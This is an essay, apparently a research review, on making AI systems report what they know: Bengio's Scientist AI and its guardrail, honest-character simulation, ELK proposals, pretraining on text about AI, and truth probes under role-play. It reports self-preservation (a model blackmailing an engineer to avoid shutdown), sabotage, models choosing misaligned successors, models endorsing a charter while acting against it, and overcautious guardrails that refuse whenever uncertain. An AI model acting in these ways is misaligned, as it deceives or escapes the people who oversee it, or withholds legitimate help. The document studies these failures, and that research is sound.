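The user chooses between these numbers by choosing the syntax of the question. Bengio explained in his talk that a question about what somebody would say gets the kind of answer a base language model would give, while a question in factual syntax gets the system's own estimate. The separation isn't complete, because what a speaker would say is also a fact about the world. Fornasiere and colleagues give the example of asking what, factually, an expert chemist would do to synthesize LSD. They want to restrict public users to factual syntax and ban them from asking how agents behave.

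Some predictions affect their own outcomes. If voters trust the system enough to elect whoever it predicts will win, a forecast for either candidate will come true. Bengio and colleagues therefore have the Predictor estimate how likely an event would be if the system announced a given probability $q$ for it. The forecast is consistent if the estimate is also $q$. Several values of $q$ may be consistent, or none, and ordinary code outside the Predictor then chooses by rules that people can inspect. Fornasiere and colleagues say that training a system to answer such hypothetical questions accurately is still an open problem.

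### What the accuracy argument assumes

Bengio and colleagues assume that, with enough data, facts will usually be central to how the most heavily weighted causal models explain what people say. They call this assumption factual latent dominance. They argue that beliefs tend to have causes in the world. A single fact about a chemical compound can explain what many different people say about it, whereas a model without that fact has to account for each context separately. Facts also constrain one another, because contradictory claims can't both be true even though people can make both.

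This is plausible when what people say depends on what is true. If the three websites were equally likely to recommend the herb whether or not it worked, their statements would correctly leave the probability that it works at 0.1, but the Predictor would learn nothing about herbs from millions of such records. It would probably also learn nothing about a dead king's last words from rumors, because people repeat what they have heard and nobody can check it.

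Another assumption, adequate semantics, is that the Predictor won't confidently rule out the intended meaning of a question unless the data justify it. The headache example shows why this is necessary. Suppose the system gave its variable the wrong meaning, so that "$x$ is true" meant that the herb doesn't work. The variable would have a prior of 0.9, and websites would recommend the herb with probability 0.2 when it was true and 0.6 when it was false. The system would predict the websites exactly as well as before, but when asked whether the herb works it would answer 25% instead of 75%. A more likely mistake is a variable that means "the leading reference book recommends this herb", which could predict the websites better than a variable for whether the herb works.

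Bengio and colleagues reply that the training data also contain paraphrases and translations of $x$, along with other statements that imply or contradict it. A variable with a hidden meaning would have to fit all this evidence, and the prior penalizes the extra complexity. This argument works well against the reversed variable, because a statement that the herb relieves headaches has to agree with clinical measurements. It is weaker against a variable that tracks what well-informed people accept, since accepted claims also agree with measurements and with one another nearly everywhere. Bengio and colleagues concede that skill with language doesn't guarantee that a statement in factual syntax has its intended meaning, and they want developers to test this.

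So the latent variables, like a truth marker, could mean either "true" or "what careful experts would endorse". The Scientist AI does have one clear advantage, because contextualized data records experts' shared mistakes only as things they said, so the correct rule isn't penalized for disagreeing with them.

The remaining assumption is that the Predictor converges to the posterior, meaning that as training continues, the share of users' queries on which the two differ by more than a shrinking margin goes to zero.

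Bengio and colleagues assume convergence and prove that unjustified confidence becomes rare. For instance, they would count it as a failure if the Predictor gave a statement a probability above 95% when the posterior gave it less than 90%, or below 5% when the posterior gave it more than 10%. In every such failure, the two probabilities differ by more than 5 percentage points. The proof is correct but adds little to the assumption, because convergence already implies that differences this large become rare.

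They also prove a result about statements whose truth follows from the observed data. With enough data and computation, using the Predictor to sort these statements into true, false and unknown gives the same answers as the ideal posterior would after unlimited data. The data leave most interesting statements uncertain. But the probability that the posterior gives an uncertain statement is a definite number, so "the posterior probability of a flood is between 0.90 and 0.95" is either true or false. Bengio proposes to train the system on statements of this form, so that it can report how uncertain it should be.

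Neither result implies that confident answers are true. If misleading data cause the posterior to assign 99% probability to a false statement, a perfect Predictor will do the same. Bengio and colleagues argue informally, rather than prove, that the Scientist AI as a whole would be accurate, and their argument also needs the assumption about meaning.

### The safety bound

Bengio and colleagues make a separate argument about the risk that training might by chance produce an imperfect Predictor whose errors lead to a serious harm. A guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the probability of that harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it with the guardrail would still raise the probability of the harm by more than a chosen limit. At every step of training, the probability of having a dangerous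 Predictor is at most $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any group when randomly initialized Predictors are grouped by their distance from the posterior. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training multiplies this fraction within a group. The bound follows from simple algebra, but showing that the product is small is hard because nobody can compute either number directly. Bengio and colleagues expect $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be small because training never rewards a Predictor for what happens after people use its answers, a condition they call consequence invariance. They expect $R_{\text{shell}}$ to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot can badly harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approves 100 crucial messages to each of them. If each error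 had an independent 1% chance, the probability of all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$.

They stress that this figure is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. This matters because a single wrong rule can produce thousands of matching errors. For example, a Predictor that learned to report what careful experts would consider safe would approve every message that could fool the experts. Bengio and colleagues answer that such a systematic failure of meaning must be rare among Predictors with similar losses, and that nothing in training selects for harmful ones. But training could favor the expert rule simply because it fits the data well.

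### What the design leaves unfinished

Bengio and colleagues list requirements for contextualization but don't provide a finished algorithm. It is harder than adding "somebody said" to every sentence, because a novel's narrator may quote a character who is reading from a newspaper, and the record has to identify all three sources. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, suggested that existing language models could label who said what and list uncontroversial facts. Bengio agreed that this was the plan for a rough first version.

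Bengio was "pretty sure" that a small percentage of errors among the verified facts wouldn't matter much. The experiments with random tags give some reason to doubt this, because models readily absorbed false definitions that carried a mostly reliable tag. Those models had no Explainer to weigh the definitions against other evidence, so we can't tell whether the Scientist AI would be equally vulnerable.

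The design also doesn't fully solve ELK. A user can ask about any belief the system can express as a natural-language statement, but the network might contain other information that never reaches the Explainer. Bengio argued in his talk that this is acceptable for safety. If the network contains the information that an action is harmless but the system answers "unknown", people miss a good opportunity but nobody gets hurt. A confident but false "harmless" is more dangerous, and for that case he relies on the results about confidence, which hold only in the limit of infinite data and computation.

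Finally, Bengio and colleagues don't want to start from a pre-trained language model, because their guarantees require a Predictor trained only on contextualized data. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions of dollars, and that LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy. Training only on contextualized data also weakens one argument for adequate semantics. That argument appeals to how well existing language models understand text, but those models learned from ordinary text. Bengio and colleagues reply that contextualization only adds information. In principle, we could recover a language model's predictions by asking the Predictor, for each possible token, whether the text continues with it. They haven't tested whether a network trained their way would learn language equally well.

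### Whether people could understand the hypotheses

Critics of an earlier version of the plan thought it focused on the wrong problem. To judge whether an action is safe, people need hypotheses that predict the data, and they need to know whether those hypotheses imply harm. If a hypothesis is a vast network that nobody can read, calculating its exact probability doesn't help. The critics thought nearly all the difficulty lay in making hypotheses understandable to people.

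They compared the plan to imitative generalization, an older proposal in which people and AI systems search for written statements that people find plausible and that together help them predict the data. People then use the same statements to answer questions they couldn't answer before. This fails if the best predictions depend on something nobody can write down in a form people understand. A predictor that tracks the diamond's vault atom by atom might detect a theft that no readable set of statements reveals. Developers who care most about performance would then be tempted to use the unreadable predictor. One critic wanted to see people use readable hypotheses to get much better at predicting the next token while still understanding why the predictions worked.

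The Scientist AI addresses part of this objection because its latent variables are sentences from the start. Fornasiere and colleagues describe a bottleneck that all predictions must pass through as readable causal claims. In the later paper, however, the Predictor can also answer immediately, without the Explainer, and a neural network produces every probability even when the Explainer takes part. A prediction such as "This compound damages the liver: 90%" is easy to read, but the reasons for the 90% may be as obscure as in any other model.

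Another participant in the debate replied that the system might not need to identify the one correct notion of harm. It could keep a set of notions, including both "harm as we mean it" and "what a person would judge to be harmful", and reject any plan predicted to cause harm under a notion with enough weight. In the 2026 paper's version of this idea, if a question has several possible meanings and one involves a hazard, the Predictor should keep that meaning as a possibility, which raises its estimate of the risk and makes the guardrail more likely to refuse.

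Whether this works depends on the weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system gives 60% to the intended notion of harm, 35% to the notion that harm is whatever experts would judge harmful, and 5% to the overcautious notion that anything people don't understand is harmful. A harmful plan that would fool the experts then gets a 65% probability of harm, and a harmless plan that nobody understands gets 5%. Many thresholds would block the first plan and allow the second. But if the intended notion has only 2% and the expert notion has 93%, the harmful plan gets 7% and the harmless one still gets 5%. The guardrail then barely separates the two plans, and a cautious developer would have to block both.

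The critics made much the same point. An ensemble that contains every possible notion of harm is safe but useless, because any action would be harmful under at least one of them. They thought that choosing a smaller set that still includes the right notion would be about as hard as finding that notion directly. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. There could still be a trade-off between safety and usefulness if the guardrail refuses whenever it is uncertain.

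The critics also asked what Bayesian methods would add to an ordinary ensemble, in which developers train several models from different random starting points and compare their answers. They regard such models as roughly equivalent to samples from a posterior. Ten models can't reliably reveal a one-in-a-thousand hypothesis, so a full posterior would be better if such unlikely hypotheses mattered. But the overcautious notion is probably likelier than that, so a system that heeded hypotheses that unlikely would heed it too and never approve anything unfamiliar. A defender answered that a usable posterior would let developers choose a suitable threshold for each situation. The critics replied that developers can already do this with ordinary classifiers, and that a posterior doesn't guarantee good answers to questions unlike those in training.

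### Criticisms and planned tests in 2026

Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem, which they also apply to the Scientist AI, applies only if several possible AIs would perform optimally in training. Bengio and colleagues avoid this in theory by requiring an objective with only one optimal Predictor. But they don't say how to construct an objective that penalizes wrong answers to questions nobody can check. Even with such an objective, training would lead to the posterior, which might give weight to the wrong meaning of a latent variable. The theorem therefore doesn't refute the design, but it shows that the design depends heavily on the prior and on the assumption about meaning.

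In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin asked whether a system whose verified facts come from mathematics and the hard sciences would generalize to subjects like psychology or fail there. Bengio answered that a failing system would show a lack of confidence, giving probabilities far from 0 and 1. That would be a safe way to fail, but he can't assume it would happen, because Canavan and colleagues found misplaced confidence about political opinions. However, they applied their methods to ordinary language models, and part of the case for the Scientist AI is that its training would produce better-calibrated doubt.

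Wiblin also suggested that current language models already represent what is true, because doing so helps them predict text. Bengio agreed, but said this isn't enough, because the system also has to learn a language in which people can ask about what is true. In his view, the verified facts matter mainly as examples of that language. The system can learn from a theorem how a statement about the world differs from a report of what somebody said, even though the theorem has nothing to do with human psychology.

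Asked by an audience member at his talk which part of the plan would be hardest, Bengio named the risk that the latent variables' meaning might drift. He had arguments against this but couldn't completely rule it out, and he suggested checking the variables' meanings against an ordinary language model's interpretation of them. This check should catch a reversed variable, but it might miss a drift from "true" toward "what people would say", because an ordinary language model could easily make the same mistake.

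Bengio and colleagues propose more direct tests. Researchers could ask about the same claim in factual syntax and as a communication act, and check that the answers differ when they should. They could also check whether answers stay the same when the question is paraphrased or translated, and whether factual syntax works in subjects where the training data consists almost entirely of communication acts.

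Bengio described two larger experiments to 80,000 Hours. In one, LawZero would train models of less than about 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, it would fine-tune a larger pre-trained model on contextualized data and measure whether deception declines as training continues. This would lose the mathematical guarantees, but he thought it might persuade companies to pay for a full-scale model. His team had already had trouble measuring lost ability. Most of the openly available models they tried scored worse on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on anything, probably because their makers had tuned them too closely to those benchmarks. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues described the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scales.

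The headache example suggests a test for a small model. Researchers could invent a world in which some sources copy one another and others judge independently, then train the model on the sources' statements about many herbs and on verified facts only about other subjects. If the model had learned to use factual syntax as intended, its estimate that an herb works should be much higher after three independent recommendations than after three copied ones, even though copied recommendations make a fourth more likely. They should also include herbs about which all the independent sources share a mistake, along with indirect evidence that reveals it. A model that had learned to take factual syntax to mean "what reliable sources accept" could pass the first test but should get these herbs wrong.

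## Whether simulating an honest character avoids translation between ontologies

The Scientist AI would state its hypotheses in sentences from the start, but developers would have to train a new kind of model to build it. Honest simulation would use a skill that language models already have. A model that can write a character's lines can put that character's beliefs into English, and some people hope to use the same skill to learn what the model itself has worked out. That hope is reasonable for questions a well-informed person could answer. For other questions, the model's knowledge has to be translated into human terms before a character can talk about it.

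### The exchange of 2023

Commenters on Nardo's post argued about this in a handful of short messages. Written out as premises, the argument goes like this:

1. To simulate a person, a model goes from what the person believes to what the person would say. Both are in human terms, so questioning a simulated honest person requires no translation from an alien ontology.
2. People often say what they think, so the training text makes an honest human character fairly easy to specify.
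3. A human-level character has only human-level beliefs. Anything beyond them requires the translation after all, and this is the case that ELK is about.
4. Honest superintelligences are hard to simulate for a different reason, which is that the training text doesn't portray superintelligences as honest. ELK could therefore be hard even if simulating an honest superintelligence were easy.
5. To portray an honest superintelligence, a text has to show superhuman behavior. Otherwise it portrays a character who merely professes to be superhuman.
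6. A model can probably produce superhuman behavior by interpolating between things it has learned. The character's other traits would then come from human ideas about superintelligences, so if everybody described superintelligences as honest, the simulated one should be honest too.

Premises 3 and 5 are objections to honest simulation, and the others defend it.

The objector said that simulating ordinary people is "just learning the human simulator". That isn't quite how ELK uses the term. In ELK, a human simulator gives the answer that a human judge would believe, while an honest character gives the answer that the character believes, and a simulated toxicologist may know a great deal that the judge doesn't. But the objection still applies, because the toxicologist also knows only what a person could know.

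### One molecule and three speakers

Suppose a model has designed a new drug, and we want to know whether it is safe to swallow. The model has learned a pattern that predicts liver damage from data on millions of compounds. No chemist has noticed this pattern, and there is no word for it.

Let $z$ be the model's internal state, including the pattern. Let $S$ be the skill of simulation, which turns a speaker's beliefs into words, and let $T$ be a translation that turns $z$ into beliefs a person could hold. The first premise is that the model already has $S$, which is surely true of any good language model, but the premise doesn't cover $T$.

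We could begin by asking an honest human expert. She looks at the evidence $x$ that a chemist would have, draws her conclusions $E(x)$ and reports them, so her answer is $S(E(x))$. There is no $T$ in this expression, so the first premise is right that we avoid the cost of translation. But we also don't get the pattern. With invented numbers, say that 10% of new designs are unsafe, and that the expert's methods catch 60% of those and never raise a false alarm. When she calls a design safe, the probability that it is unsafe is

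$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.4}{0.1 \times 0.4 + 0.9} \approx 4.3\%$$

If the pattern caught 90% of the unsafe designs, an answer based on it would reduce this probability to about 1.1%. Simulating the expert more accurately doesn't help, because a perfect simulation of her would also make her mistakes.

We could instead tell the expert what the model has computed. Her answer becomes $S(E(x, T(z)))$, and somebody has to supply $T(z)$. If we paste the model's raw activations into the prompt, an honest chemist will reply that she can't make sense of several thousand numbers. If we ask the model to brief her in English, it might write as a careful colleague would or as a salesman would. Her honesty doesn't protect us from a false briefing, because she will sincerely repeat what it leads her to believe.

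The chemist may still be useful. If she is briefed that liver enzymes split the molecule and release a known poison, she can judge whether this is plausible and suggest an experiment to check it. But such a briefing is possible only if the model's reason for concern can be put in terms of enzymes and poisons.

Finally, we could ask an honest character who is wiser than any human. The model then has to produce her beliefs about the molecule. It could translate the contents of $z$ into a form she can express, which again requires $T$. Or it could invent a confident verdict with reasons that sound deep, as a novelist might. Inventing a verdict requires no translation, but it gives us no information about the molecule.

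Defenders of simulation could reply that models already have something like $T$. If a story says that a bridge has a hidden crack and a good engineer then inspects the bridge, a model continuing the story will usually have the engineer find the crack. To do this, the model has to map what is true in the story to what a competent observer would believe. We might hope that, for a perfectly competent observer, the same skill would translate everything the model represents as true into the observer's beliefs.

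However, the stories fit both the rule that a sufficiently competent observer believes whatever is true and the rule that she believes whatever a person with excellent training and equipment would conclude. The two rules give the same answer for the bridge and for every other scene in which a human author knew the facts, but different answers for the molecule. The truth marker has the same ambiguity, because "true" and "what careful experts would endorse" fit the same labels. So the first premise is correct, but it concerns only the step from beliefs to words.

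### Thinking through an imitated human

One proposal for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) tries to train the missing translation between ontologies by making the AI do part of its reasoning inside an imitation of a human mind. Its example is a vault in which a model predicts what a camera will show.

Suppose the predictor has $n$ steps of computation and must give a fraction $p$ of them to the imitated human. The predictor runs for $n(1-p)/2$ steps, and an encoder writes its progress into the human's beliefs. The human thinks for $pn$ steps, and a decoder passes the results back to the predictor, which runs for the remaining $n(1-p)/2$ steps. With 90 steps and $p = 1/3$, each of the three turns lasts 30 steps. After the last turn, the encoder writes the predictor's conclusions into the human's beliefs again, and a small reporter answers questions by reading off what the human now believes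 about the diamond. Training adjusts every part except the imitated human.

The human's turn is meant to reward the encoder for translating well. If the encoder only lets the human watch the predicted video and draw the usual conclusions, the human's 30 steps contribute nothing and the prediction gets worse. An encoder might still translate faithfully in the middle and then mislead the human at the end, when the questions come. To prevent this, training randomly varies $p$ and the moment of the handover, so that the encoder can't distinguish a human who is about to think from one who is about to answer.

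The proposal's author accepted a counterexample from another researcher. The encoder could fill the human's mind with footage from imaginary extra cameras. The footage would accurately depict what such cameras would show, help the human think, and lead to the right answer in every training case. But if a theft would not show up on the imaginary cameras either, the human would believe that the diamond was safe. Similarly, the encoder could give an imagined chemist accurate results for every test she might think of running. If none of those tests detects the unnamed pattern, she will call the molecule safe.

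The scheme also assumes a perfect imitation of the person who labeled the training data, though the author thinks this assumption could be relaxed. It works only if the human's thinking remains useful to a predictor that may be far more capable. The author worried that a faithful translation would need more computation as the predictor became more sophisticated, while simulating a person would need the same amount. The predictor might also pass the human only the parts of the problem that the human can understand. The author put a 90% chance on every simple design having counterexamples.

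Both this scheme and honest simulation assume that a human mind can put its beliefs into words. Only the scheme includes an encoder and a reason for it to be accurate. A prompt that describes a character who "knows everything the model has computed" requires the same encoder, but ordinary training doesn't reward the model for having one.

### Whether text about AI shapes the character

The fourth and sixth premises assume that the way people write about AI affects how a simulated AI behaves. Several teams tested this in 2026. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied only the text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained two more on ordinary web text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AIs faced high-stakes choices.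 The AIs behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions. In one scenario, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to its own values. Here is how often each model chose the misaligned action before any training as a chatbot:

| Text about AI | Scenarios covered by the synthetic documents | Other scenarios |
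|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

Documents about aligned AIs had a much larger effect than documents about misaligned ones, and also improved behavior in scenarios they didn't cover. The improvement persisted after Tice and colleagues trained the models as chatbots. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about aligned AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Oddly, after chatbot training, the model trained on documents about misaligned AIs also behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text.

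These results support the idea that a model's expectations about AIs come partly from what people write about them. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about Claude, a commercial chatbot that sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the prompt had a name other than Claude. They think the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and drew on what it had learned about AIs in pre-training, most likely from science fiction. When they trained a model on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution (the developer's account of the values Claude should have), the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

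The effect is less reliable in other settings. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a larger model, similar to o4-mini, on Tice and colleagues' documents and then on mathematical reasoning and programming. The resulting models still came out in the expected order on the original two-choice questions, but with smaller gaps. Training on documents about good AIs rather than bad ones made little difference on a test of deception drawn from real ChatGPT conversations, or on most of the other chat tests. On tests where the model had to carry out tasks, neither kind of document made a significant difference on average. OpenAI suggests that both kinds may simply make the topic of alignment more prominent to the model. This is a serious problem for the sixth premise, which requires the content of the portrayal to matter.

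The two companies used different documents in their experiments, which may explain some of the disagreement. Kutasov and colleagues' documents described one particular character and its principles, and they report that the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning. Anthropic also found that models behaved better after fine-tuning if they were first trained on 41 million tokens about their own specification. This helped at every amount of fine-tuning it tried, from 1,250 examples to 80,000.

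The timing of the text may also matter. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding their documents only near the end of pre-training. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, had another model write short first-person reflections on about 10% of the pre-training documents, each in the voice of the assistant they wanted. When the reflections appeared throughout pre-training, the resulting assistant put truthfulness and justice first in moral dilemmas. When they appeared only at the end, it put learning and creativity first, as it did without any reflections. Starting early made the assistant avoid risky choices more often, by about 4 percentage points in a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 19 points in one with 3 billion parameters and more training data. Both models are tiny, so we can't tell whether the advantage keeps growing in larger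 models.

So text can make a simulated AI more inclined to choose honesty in situations that people can describe, which is good evidence for part of the fourth premise. But a human reader could understand the choices in all of these tests, and none of the tests compared the assistant's answers with something the model had worked out that people didn't know.

### Characters who only profess to be wise

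The fifth premise says that text without superhuman behavior can portray only a character who claims to be superhuman. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) show how much a character's actions can differ from what it professes, even when no superhuman knowledge is involved. They invented a world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading runs, and trained a model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter that shares out the work fairly. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest. When they tested the model on cases where a different choice was cheaper, it followed the charter 90% of the time.

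In another run, they replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples with examples that favored the cheapest crew over the one the charter prescribed. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, although in conversation it recited and endorsed the charter about as readily as before. When they used reinforcement learning on a model that reasons before it answers, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then picked the cheapest crew anyway.

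Descriptions also worked less well than demonstrations. Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the fine-tuning examples. Their largest model followed these clauses 53% of the time if it had read documents about the charter and 19% if it hadn't. The improvement shrank when they replaced the documents' worked examples of the two clauses with general descriptions. Most of these results come from one run per condition in a simple made-up setting, and Baines and colleagues expect that AI companies have better methods. Still, if a model can endorse a charter without following it, it could also endorse honesty without reporting what it has computed, and we couldn't detect this by asking the character about its values.

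A more basic reason to separate honesty from wisdom is that honesty is a disposition, while knowing which unfamiliar molecules damage the liver is an ability. People have shown honesty in many texts, so an author can portray an honest AI by having it admit an error or report an inconvenient fact. An author who lacks the ability to identify toxic molecules can't demonstrate it, and a model doesn't acquire it by reading about a character who has it.

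The distinction also limits a proposal by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who calls it "kind of wacky" but is somewhat optimistic about it. To give a model certain personas, a developer would train it on documents reporting that the technique for creating them had worked. The model would then predict that its personas behave as the documents describe, and because its predictions produce their behavior, they would behave that way. A clever model might treat reports that an unproven technique had worked as unlikely to be true. But it could also have learned that training on such documents changes models, and so treat these reports as likely to be true because training on them makes the technique work.

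In the same way, a developer could write documents saying that the model has an honest character who reports everything the model computes. If the model can put its knowledge into words but its characters don't, the documents might change that. If the model has never learned to translate its knowledge into words, the documents would only produce a character who sincerely believes that it reports everything.

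However, the fifth premise does not account for abilities that a character gets from sources other than text. Developers also train models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and a model can learn to solve these even if no author has shown it how. In 2026 the strongest assistants already outdo experts on some problems in mathematics and programming, and they explain their solutions in an ordinary assistant's voice. This did not require any text that portrays a superintelligence. Interpolation, as in the sixth premise, may have contributed, but rewards for correct answers are a more obvious source of the ability.

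Mathematics is an unusually favorable case, though. A solution earns a reward only if it passes checking, and a complete proof has to be in terms that other mathematicians or a proof checker can follow, so the reward covers translating the discovery as well as making it. With molecules, a developer could reward the assistant for correctly predicting the results of toxicity trials. The assistant might then learn to say "unsafe" whenever it detects the unnamed pattern, and we would benefit from the pattern without having a word for it. However, it would have learned to report what trials show, with no training on harms that trials miss. The character would have real superhuman ability, but its honesty about those harms would still depend on how its training generalized.

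### Whether machines have concepts that people lack

All this matters only if the model's concepts differ from ours. If they were the same, $T$ would be trivial, and the third premise would have little force. In another debate about simulators, in early 2023, one participant argued that the language models of the time left little room for a difficult translation. The participant cited the logit lens, a technique that takes a model's state partway through its computation and applies the simple transformation that normally turns the final state into word probabilities. The result is often already a sensible prediction. The participant viewed a language model as a great many shallow patterns that each add their own prediction, so that an elaborate translation step would have to be repeated many times within every layer.

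Another participant accepted this picture of those models but thought it suggested they weren't capable of the most demanding kinds of simulation, so more powerful designs might work differently. The logit lens evidence is also limited. It can reveal that a model is about to write "unsafe", but that word doesn't identify the feature of the molecule the model is responding to.

There is some reason to expect different systems to develop similar concepts. Researchers at MIT reported in 2024 that language models that are better at predicting text tend to match image models more closely in which things they represent as similar. Learning about the same world may lead different systems to similar concepts. But the comparison used pictures with human-written captions, and we would expect the match to be closest for things that people already have words for.

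The clearest evidence of a gap comes from chess. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without studying human games. DeepMind researchers searched its internal activations for concepts that appeared in its own games but not in human play, and kept the ones that another network could learn from examples. After four grandmasters studied positions that illustrated these concepts, they were better at finding AlphaZero's moves in new positions.

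So a machine can have useful concepts that the best human players lack, and people can learn at least some of them. But the study tested only four players, and the researchers kept only teachable concepts, which excluded the ones that would be hardest to translate. A language model trained on millions of books probably starts much closer to our concepts than AlphaZero did, but it could move away from them as developers train it on experiments, simulations and games. The grandmasters also learned by studying positions and moves, without a verbal definition of any concept. If the pattern in the molecule is like this, an honest character might convey it better by showing us a hundred molecules than by describing it.

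## Whether there is a belief beneath the character to ask for

A direct query can work only if the model represents what is true separately from what its current character says. Suppose a model plays the grandmother who believes a broken mirror brings bad luck. If it also came to represent the superstition as true while playing her, no way of asking would get a different answer until the role ended. Experiments in 2026 suggest that a prompted role often leaves the model's own estimate of what is true mostly intact, but some kinds of training shift it. Researchers still disagree about what their instruments measure.

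### How a truth probe works

When a model reads a statement, each layer of its network turns every token into a long list of numbers called activations. A truth probe tries to tell from these numbers whether the statement is true. To build one, researchers collect statements whose truth they know, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is the capital of Germany". They run each statement through the model and record the activations $h$ at one layer, usually at the last token, because by then the model has processed the whole statement. They then look for weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that make

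$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones.

The weights define a direction in the space of activations. To use the probe on a new statement, researchers run the statement through the model and measure how far its activations lie along that direction. The model doesn't have to answer, so no character gets a chance to lie. But the probe, like a truth marker, learns from statements that people have labeled, so "true" is again only one of the rules that fit the labels.

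### A model that plays Darwin

Physicists in Charles Darwin's day believed that an invisible medium called the aether carries light waves. A model playing Darwin will say so too. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tests whether a model also represents such statements as true while playing the role.

The main experiments used 15 personas. Ten were historical people, including Darwin, Marie Curie, Thucydides and Richard Nixon, and five were typical figures of a period, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, another model wrote 120 false statements that the persona would have believed and 120 false statements on matching topics that the persona would have rejected. Since all the statements are false, any difference in how a model treats the two sets is probably due to the persona.

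They induced the personas in four ways:

- A system prompt described the character, the period and the limits of the character's knowledge.
- Up to 32 questions with first-person biographical answers appeared in the prompt, without the person's name.
- Persona fine-tuning trained the model on 300 replies that Claude Sonnet 4 had written in character.
- Open Character Training, a longer procedure, trained the model to prefer replies that fit a written constitution for the character, then fine-tuned it on self-descriptions in the character's voice.

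Sturgeon and colleagues ran these experiments on Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and repeated the main ones on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3. When asked for its name, birthplace and similar details, Llama answered in character 100% of the time with the system prompt, 98% after persona fine-tuning, and about 50% with 32 biographical answers.

For the probe, they used 800 true and 800 false statements from an existing dataset. They rescaled the probe's scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. Persona fine-tuning raised the score of the persona's false beliefs by only 0.05 on Llama and 0.04 on Qwen. On Llama these beliefs ended up at 0.43, but they must have already been at about 0.38 before fine-tuning, probably because old scientific errors are more plausible than statements like "Paris is the capital of Germany". True statements that the persona would have accepted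 scored 0.86.

The role did lower the probe's scores for every kind of statement, including true ones, but it lowered them less for the persona's own false beliefs than for the matching falsehoods. In Llama, part of this difference had nothing to do with the persona, since more than a third of it remained when Sturgeon and colleagues replaced the biographical answers with encyclopedia facts of the same length. None remained in Qwen. The researchers also trained a separate probe to distinguish statements a persona would believe from those it would reject. This probe was 95% accurate, but its direction was almost at right angles to the truth probe's, which suggests that the truth probe doesn't just detect what the persona would say.

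Sturgeon and colleagues then tested behavior. They presented one of the persona's false beliefs as the model's own earlier statement, replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and had another model judge whether the tested model stood by the claim. In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depends on the belief. After persona fine-tuning, Llama defended the persona's false beliefs 14% of the time and Qwen 17%. Llama reasoned from these beliefs 35% of the time and Qwen 26%.

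Withdrawing a claim doesn't prove disbelief, because a modest man might give up something he believes when he hears that many experts disagree. The models often withdrew a claim while staying in character, and the instructions for Darwin described him as modest and willing to admit uncertainty. However, the fine-tuned personas defended true statements 65% of the time, so modesty can't be the whole explanation.

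The probe's score for a statement was weakly correlated (0.21) with whether the model defended it. As the score rose from one standard deviation below the average to one above, the rate at which the model defended claims rose from about 7% to 27%. Sturgeon and colleagues measured this at a layer of Llama where, in another check, a probe trained on plain text couldn't tell true from false statements in chat format. Their main comparisons use a deeper layer, where the plain-text probe could tell them apart.

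### When training changes more than the role

For comparison, Sturgeon and colleagues used models with emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model broadly harmful. Earlier experiments had produced it with insecure code, while this study mainly used bad medical advice. The researchers tested three models, adding the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 to Llama and Qwen 3. After the training, the models gave misaligned answers to 6% to 13% of open-ended questions, compared with none before.

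In these models the probe scores moved much further. Scores for false statements that denied historical atrocities or praised the people responsible rose by 0.28 on Llama and 0.15 on Qwen 3, although the training examples were about medicine. Scores for ordinary false statements, such as ones about capital cities, hardly moved. The truth direction had rotated, so Sturgeon and colleagues trained a new probe for each model. The old probes gave equal or larger shifts.

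The behavioral tests showed a similar contrast:

| Training | False claims defended, Llama | False claims used in reasoning, Llama | False claims defended, Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 14% | 35% | 17% |
| Open Character Training | 62% | 70% | 42% |
| Narrow harmful training | 56% | 82% | 43% |

The misaligned models defended false claims about half the time, compared with about a sixth in ordinary role-play. More training doesn't explain the difference, because models trained on a character with the same method and the same amount of data still changed less. But the two groups faced different falsehoods. The personas had to defend outdated beliefs, while the misaligned models had to defend claims in 13 categories, from Holocaust denial to simple geography errors.

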